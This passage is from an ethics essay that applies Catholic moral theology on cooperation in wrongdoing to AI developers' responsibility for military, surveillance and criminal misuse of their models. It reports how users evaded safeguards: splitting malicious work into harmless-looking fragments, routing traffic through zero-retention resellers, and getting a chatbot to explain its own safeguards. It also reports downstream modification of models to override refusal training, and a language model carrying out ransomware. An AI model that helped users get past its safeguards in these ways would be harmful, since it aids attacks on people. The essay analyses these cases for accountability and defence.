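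In other cases the helper needs the wrong to succeed. Grisez describes an inspector who takes bribes to approve faulty construction and hopes that the fraud works, because otherwise people will find out about the bribes. A developer would be in the same position if it took a fee to certify that a targeting model could tell soldiers from farmers, knowing that the model couldn't, and then relied on the ministry to hide the model's mistakes.

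### A feature with only one use

Companies accused of sharing a customer's purpose usually deny it, sometimes truthfully. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe considers a similar denial. A man pumps water into a cistern, knowing that it will poison the people who live there, but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe defines intentional action by the kinds of answer a person can give to the question "Why?", and his answer is not one of them, so by this definition he did not poison them intentionally. But she also asks whether people can settle what they intend just by what they say. According to Speaks's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (2004), she thought an inquiry into someone's intentions should begin with what that person does. The man's denial is easier to believe if he pumps water every day and does nothing extra for the poisoner, but hard to believe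 if he rebuilt the pump so that it could carry poison.

Suppose an army orders a model that ranks buildings as targets and places those with more civilians inside higher on the list. An army could use a forecast of when a market will be crowded either to attack the crowd or to avoid it, but this ranking seems useful only for killing civilians. Can the developer say that it does not intend civilian deaths?

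Many Catholic writers would say that a helper can share the wrongdoer's intention even while denying it, which they call implicit formal cooperation. The moral theologian Noldin, as quoted in Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012), held that a person who performs an act "ordered exclusively to the bad action" has the bad intention whatever he says. The essay compares him to a house buyer who signs a contract without noticing that it commits him to pay $5,000 by Monday. Under a related test that the American bishops adopted in 1994, cooperation is implicitly formal when no other explanation can distinguish the helper's aim from the wrongdoer's.

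Grisez thought the idea of an "implicit" intention was confused. He argued that people are aware of what they intend, even if they don't dwell on it or speak honestly about it. On his view, an "implicit" intention is an ordinary one that the helper denies and an observer infers. Flannery, by contrast, does not require a shared intention. For him, a medical student who opposes abortion but hands over the instruments has joined a situation whose meaning comes from what the abortionist intends.

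An anonymous critic in Thomistica complains that under Tollefsen's narrow test "one may do anything whatsoever provided that one wishes one weren't doing it". That is unfair to Grisez, at least, because he condemned Christine even though she wished she weren't doing it. O'Brien and Koons, in *Objects of Intention*, make a more serious charge against Grisez's school. They argue that if intention depends only on the agent's plan, and behaviour has no character of its own, the theory permits acts it was meant to rule out, including elective abortion.

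This dispute matters less for developers than one might expect, because engineers have to make sure that a feature works. Grisez himself argued that hospital administrators who must ensure that staff perform sterilizations competently cannot avoid intending that the patients become sterile, even if they would prefer to offer no sterilizations. Likewise, a team that measures how reliably its model puts the fullest buildings first has made that ordering its own goal. Watt points out in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?* that preparing to do wrong is already wrong. The army therefore did wrong when it ordered the list, and the team deliberately helped it get one, even if the team only wanted to pass the acceptance test and considered the list's use the army's business.

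A developer might still have an honest reason to build such a thing, for instance to test whether reviewing officers would notice a corrupted list. So "no other use" has to mean no other use in the circumstances where the developer supplies it. Noldin allowed for this, since he considered the circumstances of an act as well as its nature.

### Three products

A general chatbot is at the other extreme. Flannery contrasts the medical student with a receptionist who keeps visitors out of the operating room during every procedure. The receptionist's work makes sense whatever the surgeon is doing, so his help is material. A company that sells one chatbot to millions of people can make the same argument, even though it knows that some of them will use it to plan crimes.

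What a developer does after supplying a system can affect whether it shares the wrongdoer's intention. Watt (2012), in *Cooperation and Immoral Laws*, imagines a driving instructor whose pupil is on the way to a laboratory to do embryo research, which Watt thinks is wrong. If the instructor keeps teaching the pupil to change gear, he cooperates only materially in the research. If he urges her on by saying that she'll be late for her experiment, he cooperates formally. A support engineer who fixes a login fault for a secret police office is like the instructor teaching gear changes. But if the engineer rewrites the office's prompts so that the model stops leaving out suspects' children, he is working toward the same end as the police.

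A model tuned to rank people for killing is harder to judge. Its developer intends that the customer kill people on the list, so those deaths are not a side effect. But the Catholic tradition does not hold that all killing in war is wrong, so the developer's cooperation is formal only if the killings are unjust. Killing enemy commanders in a defensive war may not be wrong, but a developer who tunes a model to rank trade union leaders for killing intends murder.

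The case is harder when an army picks legitimate targets, such as enemy commanders, but bombs them at home with their families, without a military need great enough to justify the families' deaths. The developer wants the commanders dead, but not their families. Watt discusses a similar case, in which a spy distracts an enemy soldier by letting him find a lever that the soldier wrongly believes will release gas and kill civilians. The soldier may not want to kill anyone and may just like pulling levers. Watt still counts the spy's plan as formal cooperation, because the spy intends the soldier to make a choice that is indefensible given what the soldier believes. By that reasoning, a developer also cooperates formally if it wants the army to carry out the strikes and knows that the army expects to kill the families without sufficient reason. On a narrower view, the developer shares only the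 aim of killing the commanders and accepts the families' deaths as a side effect. That seems a weak defence if the developer knows that the army always strikes at night, when everyone is home.

When a customer orders a model built to an unlawful specification, like the ranking that favours crowded buildings, the wrong is part of the order, so a developer that accepts it makes the customer's plan its own task. Keeping the offending words out of the contract doesn't help the developer, just as it didn't help Christine. But some unlawful orders aren't immoral. A specification might break a rule on storing data in order to find earthquake survivors, in which case the developer has a legal problem but may not be cooperating in any wrong.

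### Shooting at the legs

A developer may also say that its help to a wrongdoer is meant to make the wrong less bad. Watt considers someone who advises a violent criminal to shoot only at the legs, or to choose a victim who is not a child. Watt calls this formal cooperation even though the adviser means well, because the adviser intends that the criminal shoot somebody in the legs. The adviser could say "Don't kill anyone" or "Don't shoot children" without this problem, because neither statement is a recommendation to shoot.

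Watt makes the same distinction about laws. In her example, a prison governor may announce severe punishment for rape while tolerating other sex between prisoners. But if he issues consent forms for prisoners to fill in before each encounter, he is inviting them to prepare for something Watt thinks wrong. Readers who don't share her view of sex can still accept the distinction between forbidding the worst forms of a practice and giving instructions for the rest.

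Pruss (2017), in *Counseling the lesser evil*, gives the best reply to this kind of argument. Few people would blame someone who told a would-be murderer, "Don't kill me: here, take my laptop!" Pruss argues that the speaker wants the attacker to prefer theft to murder, which is a good preference to have. People usually drop an option once they prefer another, so the plan works equally well if the attacker goes home without the laptop. The speaker therefore foresees the theft but does not intend it. Pruss says he is "not very confident" of the argument.

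Watt answered him in the comments under the post. She argued that agreeing theft is less bad will not by itself make a murderer change course. He has to seriously consider stealing, and it is wrong to want him to. In her view, a commander who has lost control of his soldiers may tell them not to massacre their captives, but may not suggest mutilating them instead. Pruss asked whether the commander could say that murder is worse than mutilation. Watt thought he could, if he intended only that the soldiers not murder.

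Suppose a developer offers to make an unjust bombing campaign more precise. Much depends on why the campaign is unjust. If the cause is just and the only wrong is that the air force bombs whole districts to hit a few depots, accurate bombing might end the wrong, and the developer would be more like someone teaching a reckless driver to brake. Watt accepts in another article that regulating an act can be permissible when the act is at least potentially permissible.

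If the campaign is part of a war of conquest, every strike is wrong, however accurate. The developer is cooperating formally if it tunes its model to the campaign's target list and measures success by the number of buildings destroyed. It is only limiting harm if it supplies a warning that an address is a school, or a check that blocks strikes on hospitals, because these succeed when a bomb does not fall. A tool that recommends a smaller bomb falls between these cases. On Watt's view, the recommendation is advice on how to do wrong, as with the legs. Following Pruss, the developer could say that it wants the crews only to prefer the small bomb to the large one, and would be glad if they did not fly at all.

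The best argument for supplying the tool is that families in the next street may survive because of it, and their lives matter more than the developer's wish to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. Catholic tradition gives this argument some support. America's *Lesser Evil* (2007) notes that Catholic moralists have sometimes allowed people to help carry out a lesser evil, not just counsel it. But the tool contributes to the bombing itself, and an air force that can hit its targets may decide to bomb more often and closer to homes. The developer also has to want the crews to keep using its tool. Grisez warns that people who help a group do wrong tend, out of solidarity, to start hoping that the group succeeds.

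I find that neither side wins outright, and that the intermediate tool remains a real dilemma.

A developer in this position can at least ask what it would do if the air force used the tool to double the number of strikes. If the developer would carry on as before, limiting harm is probably not its purpose.

### What contract terms show

A company's engineers and sales staff may have different reasons for the same deal, so what the company agreed to as a whole is usually better evidence of its intention than any one employee's remarks.

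A developer that agrees to a clause permitting "any lawful use" accepts a wide range of possible uses, some of them probably bad, without choosing a particular one. Doing so does not mean it intends the worst of them. But the clause is a weak defence, since a lawful use can still be wrong.

A developer comes closer to sharing the wrongdoer's intention when their agreement specifically provides for the wrong. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *What is the Principle of Cooperation in Evil?* describes the head of a Catholic hospital who secures its finances through a partnership with another hospital. The deal includes providing rooms where the partner will perform sterilizations, which the Church forbids. The Center calls this implicit formal cooperation, because he arranges for the wrong as a means to a good end. A broad licence comes close to this if an annex names a wrongful use and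 the developer promises to make the model good at it.

An exclusion is evidence that the developer does not intend the excluded use, but it is only weak evidence about the remaining uses. The reason for the exclusion also matters, because a developer that refuses a use only until its model is reliable enough has not rejected the customer's aim. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was too unreliable, whereas the fourteen Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) who filed a brief supporting the company reject such weapons on principle. If Watt is right about regulation, the wording matters too, since "No ranking of civilians for attack" is a ban, while "Rank civilians for attack only with a colonel's signature" is an instruction for doing wrong.

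A developer that prohibits a use but never enforces the prohibition has done little more than verbally deny that it intends that use. Thomistica gives the example of a shopkeeper who hands free goods to a mafia collector and tells himself that it is a promotion. He is giving in to extortion, whatever he calls it. But a developer may fail to enforce a rule simply because it cannot see what the customer does. Grisez's police officer, by contrast, ignores crimes in return for a percentage of the proceeds. The officer intends the crimes to succeed, and so would a developer that ignored violations because its income depended on them. Whether a developer may choose not to look is a separate question about knowledge.

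Charging per use does not usually mean that a developer shares a customer's wrongful intention. In *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, Oderberg (2017) asks whether the helper benefits directly from helping or through the wrong. In his example, Tom gives Vincent money for a boat to use for people-trafficking, and Vincent will repay him double out of the proceeds. Oderberg treats this as material cooperation, but impermissible because Tom uses the trafficking as a means to his profit. Grisez would call it formal cooperation, as he does when someone supplies a tool for a theft in exchange for a share. A developer that charges for each query earns its money when the model runs, whatever the customer does next. It would be in Tom's position if it received a bonus for each person killed or evicted. If it charges for each target that the model proposes, it gets paid before anyone strikes,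 but it may come to rely on an unjust campaign continuing.

### A firm that wants only revenue

A company that wants only money can still intend a customer's wrong as a means of getting it. A taxi driver who accepts a thousand dollars for a clean getaway wants only money, but he intends the robbers' escape. Christine, too, wanted only a legitimate contract. Knowing that a firm's end is revenue doesn't settle which means it chose.

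Sometimes, though, a firm is right that it did not share the wrongdoer's intention. Grisez describes a gun store owner who learns that a regular customer uses his purchases to carry out contract murders, but keeps selling to him simply for profit. Grisez says that this is only material cooperation, since the owner gets his price whether or not the customer shoots anyone, but that the owner would hardly be justified. A developer that keeps serving an army it knows to be massacring civilians could truthfully say that it never intended any deaths, but it would still need a stronger reason than revenue to continue.

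## What must a developer know, or try to find out?

Grisez's gun store owner has learned that one customer kills people for money. Developers seldom know anything so specific. A developer may know only that some of its users will do wrong. It may know that a particular customer is likely to do wrong. Or it may know of a particular wrongful act that someone is planning or has carried out. Its obligations depend on which of these it knows.

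### A billion users

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a billion people use a chatbot and one in a million is planning serious violence. The developer's software flags nine in ten of the planners and wrongly flags one in ten thousand other users. Human reviewers read the flagged conversations, keeping nine in ten of the real planners on the list and clearing ninety-nine in a hundred of the innocent people. Of the people still on the list, 200 planners and ten innocent people, perhaps novelists, have named a target, a method and a time.

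| Group (invented figures) | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Chance that a member is planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in a million |
| Users whom the software flags | 900 | 100,000 | about 1 in 112 |
| Users who still worry the reviewers | 810 | 1,000 | about 45% |
| Users who have named a target, a method and a time | 200 | 10 | about 95% |

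A developer can be almost certain that some of its users are violent, yet have no reason to suspect any given one. Phone companies and shops that sell kitchen knives are in the same position. If this kind of knowledge made a supplier complicit, few businesses could avoid complicity. The US Supreme Court relied on much the same reasoning in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) when it refused to treat social media companies as terrorists' accomplices. The developer still has to make misuse harder by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by watching for signs of misuse.

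How much a developer must do depends on who can use the product and for what. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that older hacking tools needed a skilled operator, which limited the number of users. AI agents that break into computers need far less skill, so their developers cannot predict how many people will use them or how competent those people will be. Happe, Cito and Wachter argue from the principle of doing no harm that developers should withhold a tool that helps attackers significantly more than it helps defenders.

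A flagged user is almost nine thousand times as likely to be guilty as a random user, but more than 99 in 100 flagged users are innocent. So a flag justifies a closer look, but not a call to the police. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 100,900 flagged cases would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly ten people's work for a year. A real service's numbers would be less tidy, but a company with a billion users could afford many more than ten reviewers.

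Once reviewers have finished, the developer knows that certain users are quite likely to do wrong, and it should at least stop helping them. Deciding whom to report is harder. If it reports everyone who still worries the reviewers, it sends the police after 1,000 innocent people. If it reports only those who have named a target, a method and a time, it misses 800 of the 1,000 planners. A better classifier would reduce both errors, but no threshold would eliminate both.

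A developer with one large customer can't excuse its ignorance by saying it has too many users to check. If a police ministry has harassed journalists for years, a developer that sells it software for transcribing phone calls knows before anyone uses the software that the ministry is likely to misuse it. The developer can also investigate in ways that would be impractical with a billion users, such as reading the ministry's record, meeting its officers and asking what happened to the last official who broke the rules.

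### Why the helper did not know

Paragraph 209 of the Catholic document *Magnifica Humanitas* deals with people who unknowingly cooperate in wrongdoing. In the theological tradition, whether they are to blame depends on why they did not know.

If the taxi driver outside the bank had polite passengers carrying briefcases, he could not have found out their plan by any reasonable effort. Theologians call this *invincible* ignorance, and it excuses him. If they were loading a shotgun on the back seat and he never looked in the mirror, his ignorance was *vincible*, meaning that ordinary care would have cured it, and he is to blame for his carelessness. If he heard the word "hostage" and turned up the radio to avoid hearing the rest, his ignorance was *affected*, meaning that he preferred it. Thomas Aquinas describes people who want not to know, so that they will have an excuse for sinning or so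 that nothing will hold them back, and he thought such ignorance makes the wrong more voluntary, if anything.

Aquinas also imagines a man who wants to kill his enemy and does so by accident, mistaking him for a stag. The man did not know whom he was shooting, but he would have shot even if he had known. A sales director who never asks what a ministry wants the software for, and who would have signed the contract whatever the answer, is in a similar position.

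Nobody has to investigate everything, but theologians usually expect more effort when the possible wrong is graver and when the helper is well placed to find out. An arms dealer selling missiles must therefore ask questions that a grocer selling bread need not. Wrongdoers can also hide their purpose well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, and some learned otherwise only after a promotion into the inner circle. A junior microbiologist there might have had no way to find out, but that is harder to believe of a laboratory director who noticed that every promising colleague stopped talking about work after a promotion.

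### Selling what one cannot see

Anthropic could not see what the Department did with Claude, so on the day of the Minab strike it could not have remedied the ignorance that Amodei later admitted. It may have been able to do so earlier, when the parties were settling the terms, and one may fairly ask why it agreed to work without that information.

Anthropic could answer that the Department would never have let a supplier read its secrets, and this is probably right. It also seems unfair to say the company preferred not to know, because it asked Palantir about the Venezuela raid, and Michael then held the question against it. But a developer that cannot learn what it is helping to do can't correct its mistakes, so it needs a stronger reason to sell. It also has to rely more on what it can know beforehand, such as how often the model errs on this kind of task and how the customer has handled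 its own past errors.

When a developer places engineers inside the armed forces, as OpenAI has agreed to do, those engineers may learn things that secrecy rules forbid them to tell their managers. The company's executives can then truthfully say that they do not know, although some of their employees do. If the company likes the arrangement for that reason, its ignorance is affected, meaning that it chooses not to know. A sensible contract would give the engineers someone they are allowed to tell.

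Some commercial products also keep the developer from seeing harm. Under "zero data retention", a developer agrees not to store a customer's conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but Anthropic found that it can also hide misuse. In May 2026 its software blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform disguised its traffic as American and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

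Selling a service that doesn't keep conversations does not by itself show that a developer prefers ignorance. Software can refuse a dangerous request without anyone storing the conversation, so privacy and safety conflict less than they seem. Better evidence is what the developer does after learning that criminals are using the service to avoid detection. It might vet the partners who resell the service, or limit it to customers whose identity it has checked. If it does nothing because the criminals pay well, it has begun to prefer not to know.

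A developer that publishes a model's weights, so that anyone can run it on their own computer, permanently gives up its ability to see how the model is used. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that duties follow control. Whoever controls a system's monitoring and its thresholds for intervening owes care and good faith to the people who use it, and parties that share the control share the duties. He leaves open how this applies to open-weight models, but by the same logic, a developer should investigate possible misuse before the release, while it still has some control.

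### The Iranian targeting handbooks

The best-documented cases of a developer discovering misuse come from Anthropic's investigators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the company published its findings on 10 September, covering operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One was an account linked to Iran, whose user had Claude help build a program that gathered public information about American naval forces in the region and turned it into "targeting handbooks". The material included names of American personnel taken from captions on military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in equipment found on ships, including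 satellite terminals and industrial controls.

Anthropic banned the account, built new software to detect similar use, and passed what it had learned to government authorities. Anthropic does not say when it banned the account or how long the account had been active, so outsiders cannot judge whether it acted quickly. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether Iran used the material in any operation. The only account of the case comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing vigilant but also in not admitting that Claude had helped write the handbooks.

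A casuist would first ask whether the user was doing wrong. If this happened after the bombing of Iran began, an Iranian officer looking for enemy warships was doing a normal wartime job, and American staff were reportedly using Claude to find targets in Iran. Whether either side was in the wrong depends on whether the war was just and on what each chose to attack. Anthropic did not need to settle that before closing the account, since a company may turn down a customer without proving that he did wrong. It also had a second reason to close the account, which had used Claude to design parts of a domestic surveillance system for the Iranian state, combining number-plate recognition with the interception of phones' identifiers, and had analysed the membership of a private Telegram group of 244 people.

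Anthropic therefore knew a great deal about a customer it never wanted but very little about the one with which it had a $200 million agreement. The difference came from who controlled the servers and does not show bad faith. Still, a developer should be careful about citing its success in catching strangers as evidence that it would notice wrongdoing by a government customer.

Anthropic also describes how users hide what they are doing. An Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran split the job into small web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the work came in fragments. A buyer at a Moscow design bureau asked for price quotes and tender documents that also looked routine when taken separately. A developer that knows about this tactic and still checks requests only one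 at a time will miss such users through ignorance it could cure.

### The flagged user in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. After the killer's name became public, the company discovered a second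 account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave it to the police. O'Leary added that OpenAI would have reported the first account under its newer rules. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

In suits filed on 29 April, however, families of the victims allege that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders chose to close the account instead (Michigan Public, 2026). The plaintiffs in later suits, covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), allege that OpenAI's investigators found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators.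 OpenAI denies the claims. British Columbia sued on 21 September, making a similar allegation about the company's leaders, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a threat can be credible without being imminent, and eight months passed between the ban and the shootings. OpenAI seems to have been reporting people in the bottom row of the invented table, while its investigators, if the plaintiffs are right, were worried about someone in the row above. The company has since changed its threshold, which O'Leary wrote now allows for users who never discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. The new threshold would probably have led the police to visit this user, though nobody can say whether a visit would have prevented the killings. It will also lead them to visit more people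 who were never going to hurt anyone.

If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI knew about the threat because its investigators had found it, but someone with other responsibilities decided what to do about it. A public relations department is a poor judge of a threat, since it will be thinking about how a report would look. That is a reason to let the investigators report to the police themselves, or at least to require a written reason for overruling them.

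Failing to report someone is also different from helping them. The plaintiffs do allege help, saying that ChatGPT played a crucial role in the events, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports a journalist's finding that the chatbot taught the shooter to get around its safeguards. Aquinas held that a person who fails to denounce a thief shares the duty to repay the victim only if his office obliges him to speak. An AI developer holds no such office in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI had already read the conversations, perhaps nobody else had, and its own product was part of them, so it seems nearer to a public official than to a passer-by.

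### Privacy and secrecy

Developers have strong reasons to monitor conversations, but also strong reasons not to turn chatbots into informers. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent thoughts that they will never act on, and some will stop asking for help if they expect the police to read what they write. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a compromise. Software scans for warning signs, trained staff with limited access read what it flags, a smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Most users' conversations never reach a human reader. This compromise seems roughly right, provided users know about it in advance. Lange points out that users cannot inspect a developer's monitoring, and he counts candour among the things developers owe them.

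Psychotherapists faced this problem before AI developers did. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even when that requires breaching confidentiality. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist has met the patient, while a reviewer at an AI developer has only a transcript. It also assumes that the police can be trusted. A developer that reported every "threat to public order" in a dictatorship would be turning in dissidents, and would therefore be complicit in wrongdoing.

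Bill C-34, which Canada's government introduced on 10 June, would give chatbot companies a general duty to act responsibly. One advocate interviewed by Ridder (2026) in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* thought its effect would depend heavily on the details.

A state's secrecy deserves some respect too, since a leaked target list can get soldiers killed. Secrecy is a reason to limit who checks how the state uses the system, but not a reason to forgo checks. The Department could give the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor to a few Anthropic employees with security clearances, or have an independent inspector read the high-scoring prompts and tell the company only whether anyone had broken an agreed limit. If a customer refuses even this, the developer should ask what the customer has done to earn its trust. The developer should not assume that Congress is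 watching instead, given how much the Pentagon withholds from Congress about military AI.

### Once a developer knows

Sometimes a developer should simply warn the customer. If it discovers that its model treats old building records as current, it should tell the model's users that day, because they may not know. A warning is less useful when the customer is the wrongdoer, who will mostly use it to hide better.

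A developer that knows a customer is using its model to do serious wrong should normally withdraw, for the same reason as the gun store owner. Withdrawal works best when the developer runs the service, as Microsoft did for the Israeli intelligence unit. It is much less effective when the customer already has what it needs. Anthropic banned a user who had designed a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so the ban ended the design work but did not shut the platform down. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts of weapons engineers in northern Yemen, they had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

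A developer that bans a user can also lose track of them. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge account, but the user opened another one that the company did not find. So where lives are at risk, a developer should consider reporting a user as well as banning them, and it should keep looking for them afterward.

Reporting is hardest when the wrongdoer is a government. The police may work for the ministry involved, and an employee who tells a newspaper about a classified operation may go to prison. An inspector general, a court or a legislative committee might be able to hear the complaint lawfully. Before signing a contract with a government, a developer should find out which of them can, and make sure the contract protects employees who report to them.

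## How close is a developer to what its model helps to do?

A developer that knows what a customer is doing must also ask how close its help comes to the wrong, because Liguori required a weightier reason for closer help. Grisez notes in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others’ Wrongdoing* that later manual writers never agreed on precise tests for closeness. In their examples, closeness depends on how much time passes between the help and the wrong, how many free choices other people still have to make, how specifically the help fits that wrong, and whether the help is part of the wrong act itself.

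These kinds of closeness often occur together, but one can be present without another. A forger may make a passport in January for an assassin who will use it in December. His help comes early but is tailored to one crime. A waiter who brings the assassin coffee ten minutes before the shooting is much nearer in time but has contributed almost nothing. A soldier who buries a mine beside a school path may kill a child eleven years later, but the killing is entirely his own because nobody else has to decide to kill in between. Help can also be part of the wrong act itself while being ordinary. Grisez treats a secretary who types her employer's lies as an immediate cooperator, although typing is a very general skill.

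Time seems to matter least. The forger would be no more to blame if the assassin used the passport the next day. Counting free choices is more useful but can mislead, because three officials who initial every form they receive don't put a supplier three steps further away. (Whether an officer who approves strikes in this way makes a real choice is a separate question.)

Grisez doubts that closeness matters in itself. He grants that closer help tends to be worse, but he thinks this is only because it is more likely to draw the helper into the wrongdoer's plans, harden the wrongdoer and mislead onlookers. For example, Jesus carried his own cross to Calvary, and so gave immediate help to a grave injustice without doing wrong. This example refutes the manual writers who thought immediate help always wrong, or wrong whenever more than property was at stake, but not Liguori, who required only a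 reason weighty enough to match the closeness of the help.

*Co-operation In Evil* (Fisher, 1994), an article for doctors and nurses, similarly uses team solidarity, which Grisez also warns about, to explain why remote help is easier to justify. Fisher adds that closeness doesn't settle intention, since someone may want the wrong done while helping from a distance, or hate it while helping in the same room.

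A company that works closely with a customer usually knows more about what the customer is doing and has more power to stop it. A model running on a classified network is an exception, because its developer may be closely involved in the customer's work without being able to see or stop much of it.

### Six kinds of help

Older casuists judged many commercial and medical cases, and their verdicts give some reference points for judging AI assistance. The table ranks six kinds of help by how close they are to the wrongdoing, starting with the most remote. In each case, the customer uses the help to do something wrong that the developer doesn't intend.

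| Kind of help | Nearest settled case | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | The grape-picker whose grapes become a drunkard's wine | Very remote |
| Downloadable weights | The manufacturer of morphine, some of which reaches addicts | Remote |
| A general paid service | The taxi driver who takes a passenger to a likely brothel | Remote as a whole; proximate for some single answers |
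| Access on a military network | The arms supplier to one government | Proximate for intelligence and targeting; remote for office work |
| A model adapted for the customer | The anaesthetist at a wrongful operation | Proximate |
| Engineers beside the targeting staff | The assistant who supports the surgeon's every step | Proximate, and sometimes immediate |

Before published research can hurt anyone, somebody has to read it, train a model with it, build a product and decide to misuse the product. Barrera calls an act that others later misuse "the occasion (but not the cause)" of the wrong, and most research fits that description. A paper on recognising objects in fog is as useful to ambulance drivers as to bomber crews. A paper on working out from phone records which flats are full at night would sit higher on the scale, even if the same number of choices separated it from any harm.

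Releasing a model's weights for download brings its developer a step closer to what the model helps to do, because the weights are ready to use. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model without understanding how it was made, and can also change it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies and individuals who modify somebody else's model, and notes that they can override its training to refuse dangerous requests. The original developer is unlikely to foresee every such change, and the risks may be greater once the weights are public.

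Releasing a model's weights can be more dangerous than offering a paid service and still be more remote from a particular wrong, because remoteness describes how the help connects with that wrong. The size of the danger counts separately, as one of the reasons against releasing the weights at all. Fisher similarly regards a chemist who dispenses morphine to suspected addicts as more closely involved than the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer supplies more addicts than any one chemist does.

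With a paid service, the developer's own computers produce each answer at the moment of use, when the developer could still refuse. The service also tailors each answer to the request. An electricity company sends the same current to a hospital and a torturer, but a chatbot that helps a user word a threat to a named witness has written that threat. So an answer that helps with a crime is close to that crime, even though the decision to sell the service may be remote from it.

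Access on a military network resembles downloadable weights in that the customer may hold copies the developer can't monitor or withdraw. But the developer is closer to what the model helps to do on a military network, because it chose this customer, negotiated the terms and can foresee the kinds of use, which include killing. Closeness also depends heavily on the task. When the same model fills in leave forms, that work brings the developer about as close to an unjust strike as the company that printed the forms.

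A developer that adapts a model for a customer has done some of the customer's own work. Suppose a developer spends March training a model to recognise one army's rocket launchers in the customer's drone footage. That developer is closer to the customer's strikes the following winter than the developer of a general model that the customer used the night before them. An anaesthetist is a fair comparison, because the anaesthetist's skill is general but the dose is chosen for one patient. *Sin, Cooperation in* classes the anaesthetist's help as proximate and that of a nurse who prepares the instruments as remote.

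The older verdicts are not fully consistent. Fisher reports that traditional authors allowed a nurse to hand over instruments at a wrongful operation if this was exceptional in her routine work, but forbade handing over an instrument that could only serve an immoral purpose. Bioethics in Brief, however, condemns the midwife who passes ordinary instruments. The order of the six kinds of help is therefore more certain than how far apart they are.

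Engineers who work beside targeting staff are close by almost every measure, but not everything they do is. Someone who resets passwords is like the engineer in Fisher's list who keeps a hospital's utilities running. Someone who rewrites a query while the staff compile that night's targets is more like the theatre assistant whom the older authors condemned, who supports every step and stands ready to take over. Working there also tends to make engineers share the staff's aims, for the reason Fisher gives about teams. An engineer who has spent six months with a targeting cell will probably want its strikes to hit.

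### Preparing the wrong and taking part in it

Someone who compiles a list of targets gives mediate help, which means helping to prepare an attack, because somebody must still decide to strike. If the people on the list are civilians, the compiler has helped prepare a massacre, but the help is still mediate. An engineer who corrects the coordinates for a missile crew that already has its order to fire gives immediate help, because the engineer is taking part in the attack itself.

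Surveillance is different because unjustly listening to journalists is already a wrong, so a model that transcribes and sorts their calls for a ministry carries out part of that wrong, even if no journalist is later arrested. Likewise, a model that controls a weapon, selecting people and firing at them without a person's approval, carries out part of the wrong if the attack is unjust. Anthropic's two exclusions therefore cover uses in which the model's work would be part of any wrong done. Anthropic gave other reasons for them, but a casuist might have drawn much the same line, though without limiting the protection to Americans.

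A developer's closeness to the wrong also depends on who runs the model. If the ministry sends its recordings to a bureau to be typed up, the bureau takes part in the surveillance. A company that sold the ministry a tape recorder has given only mediate help, even if it knew what the recorder was for. A developer that processes the recordings on its own servers is like the bureau, and one that hands over a copy of the model is like the company. For surveillance, then, a hosted service can be closer to the wrong than a copy on a government network, which reverses their order in the table.

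### Whose act is the model's help?

The comparison with the bureau assumes that a model's work counts as its developer's, as a clerk's work counts as the employer's. The manuals give little guidance on this because the tools in their cases were ladders and keys. Happe and colleagues describe older hacking tools similarly, as passive instruments with a limited set of actions and a target that the operator specified. An AI agent, a model that plans and carries out steps toward a goal, takes actions that people can't fully explain beforehand or afterwards. Their paper cites JadePuffer, a case from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation (locking a victim's files and demanding payment) that a language model performed entirely.

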